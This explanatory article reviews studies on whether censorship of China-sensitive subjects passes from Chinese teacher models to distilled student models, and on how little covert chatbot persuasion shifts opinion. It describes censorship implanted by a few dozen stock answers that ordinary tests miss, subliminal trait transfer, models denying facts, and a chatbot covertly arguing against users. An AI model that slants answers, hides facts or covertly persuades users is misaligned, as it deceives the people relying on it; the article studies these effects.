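Distillation is less direct because the student model learns only from the teacher's answers. It is not obvious why a student trained on answers about bond prices would learn to avoid discussing Tiananmen.

In August 2026 the Swedish business site Realtid misreported a study of whether a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers could inherit its silence on subjects Beijing censors. Staunstrup (2026), in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* ("Chinese censorship leaks into American AI"), wrote that it could, but the study found the opposite.

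In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then put 152 pairs of questions to the teacher, the student and the original GPT-OSS. Each pair matched a subject sensitive in China with a similar one elsewhere, such as Tiananmen with the Gwangju massacre in South Korea, or Taiwan with Kosovo. This helps to distinguish censorship of China-related subjects from a general reluctance to discuss difficult ones. Half the pairs were about politics and half about economic events, such as the freezing of bank deposits in Henan.

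Four AI judges from different American companies scored every answer from 0 (uncensored) to 100. On the political questions, DeepSeek averaged 71 for the Chinese subjects and 26 for the others. The student averaged 14 and 15, close to the original GPT-OSS's 16 and 15. DeepSeek's answer about the famine of the Great Leap Forward cited the weather and mismanagement as causes and declined to give a death toll. The student's answer cited collectivisation and inflated grain quotas.

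*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, the team's announcement of the work, reports that the AI judges agreed closely with human reviewers on a sample of 96 scores. It also says that the financial training text contained nothing sensitive about China. The study therefore shows that one narrow kind of distillation did not transfer censorship between one pair of models, but Semafor notes that it does not establish why. The team works for CTGT, which builds specialised models for banks and other regulated firms. CTGT says the models it sells do not use Chinese ones, but the findings are still useful to its business.

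An earlier study, *R1dacted*, had similar results. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that DeepSeek-R1 refused or answered with a stock statement. They then tested these questions on six smaller models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, drawn largely from R1. None of the six refused or gave stock answers more than 0.3% of the time. They included the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in which Rager and colleagues found signs of memorised party positions. Naseh and colleagues counted only refusals and stock statements, so they could have missed subtler slant.

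To test the effect of including censored answers, they then trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. The model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%), and its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. The censorship also spread to other subjects that are sensitive in China. A developer who accidentally includes a few dozen such answers in the training text could therefore pass on the censorship, and ordinary performance tests would not reveal it.

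Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, found that removing every answer about China from the training data may not stop a student model from inheriting its teacher's denial of facts. He had Qwen3.5-9B answer 20,000 general prompts like those used to fine-tune Olmo 3, removed the four examples that a classifier flagged as sensitive about China, and trained a small Llama base model on the rest. On the 90 questions from Casademunt and colleagues, the student still denied about 35% of the relevant facts, compared with about 1% for the original Llama and 44% for Qwen.

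The comparison with 1% may exaggerate the effect, because a base model without chat training is less likely to give a direct answer. But when Conmy added 660 questions about China with honest answers from Google's Gemma, the rate fell to about 5%. With Qwen's answers to the same questions, it rose to 48%.

| Study | Teacher and student | Training text | Censorship in the student |
|---|---|---|---|
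| Naseh and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, six Qwen and Llama models | About 800,000 examples | At most 0.3% of answers |
| Naseh and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, small Qwen model | 1,000 examples and 30 stock answers on Taiwan | 95.5% of answers on Taiwan |
| Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla | DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B | Financial reasoning | No more than in the original |
| Conmy | Qwen3.5-9B, small Llama base model | 20,000 general examples, filtered | About 35% of facts denied |

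One possible mechanism is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from text that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers told a model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes developed a preference for cats too.

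Subliminal learning seems to depend on the two models starting from the same parameters. CTGT's teacher and student started from different parameters, which may be why nothing passed between them. Conmy's models did too, so he thinks subliminal learning is an unlikely cause of his result. He mentions early follow-up work suggesting that general political content in the training text may be responsible. For example, Qwen's cautious answers about other governments might train a student model to defer to official accounts.

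The students also differed in how much they had to learn. GPT-OSS already had OpenAI's post-training and learned only finance from DeepSeek. Conmy's Llama had no post-training, so it learned from Qwen how to answer almost everything. If this explains why the results differed, the risk is small for a bank that distils a narrow skill into a finished American model and larger for a start-up that builds a general chatbot from a base model and a Chinese teacher. Training GPT-OSS on Conmy's general examples would help to check this. Conmy's result also comes from a single blog post about one pair of small models.

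None of these studies suggests that Alibaba or DeepSeek meant to influence the students. But the findings are relevant to a debate in Washington, where officials worry, according to Semafor, that heavy use of Chinese models could gradually shift American opinion towards Beijing's views.

### How much slanted answers change opinions

That worry assumes that slanted answers persuade people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested a related question in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly.

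Slanted answers, like the covert arguments, appear only when a user raises the subject, and they are often weaker than those arguments. The chatbot in the experiment was trying to change people's minds, while GPT-4o describes the Communist Party somewhat more favorably in Chinese than in English. A few such answers probably have little effect on people who already have a view.

The experiment is less reassuring about subjects people know little about. Its participants already had views on the economic policy, and the chatbot had to argue against them. Someone asking who owns a disputed island may have no view and may accept the answer. The two figures also measure changes in opinion, not in factual knowledge. A student who reads that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist has learned something false, even if the student's political opinions stay the same. If a model leaves out the camps in Xinjiang,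 a user who has never heard of them has no reason to ask about them.

A small effect might also add up across very many users, or grow over several years, although an eight-week experiment cannot show that. A government that wants to change foreign opinion quickly would probably do far better with a chatbot that argues openly, provided people are willing to talk to it. But slanted answers cost the state almost nothing, because much of the text that produces them is propaganda it already publishes for its own citizens.
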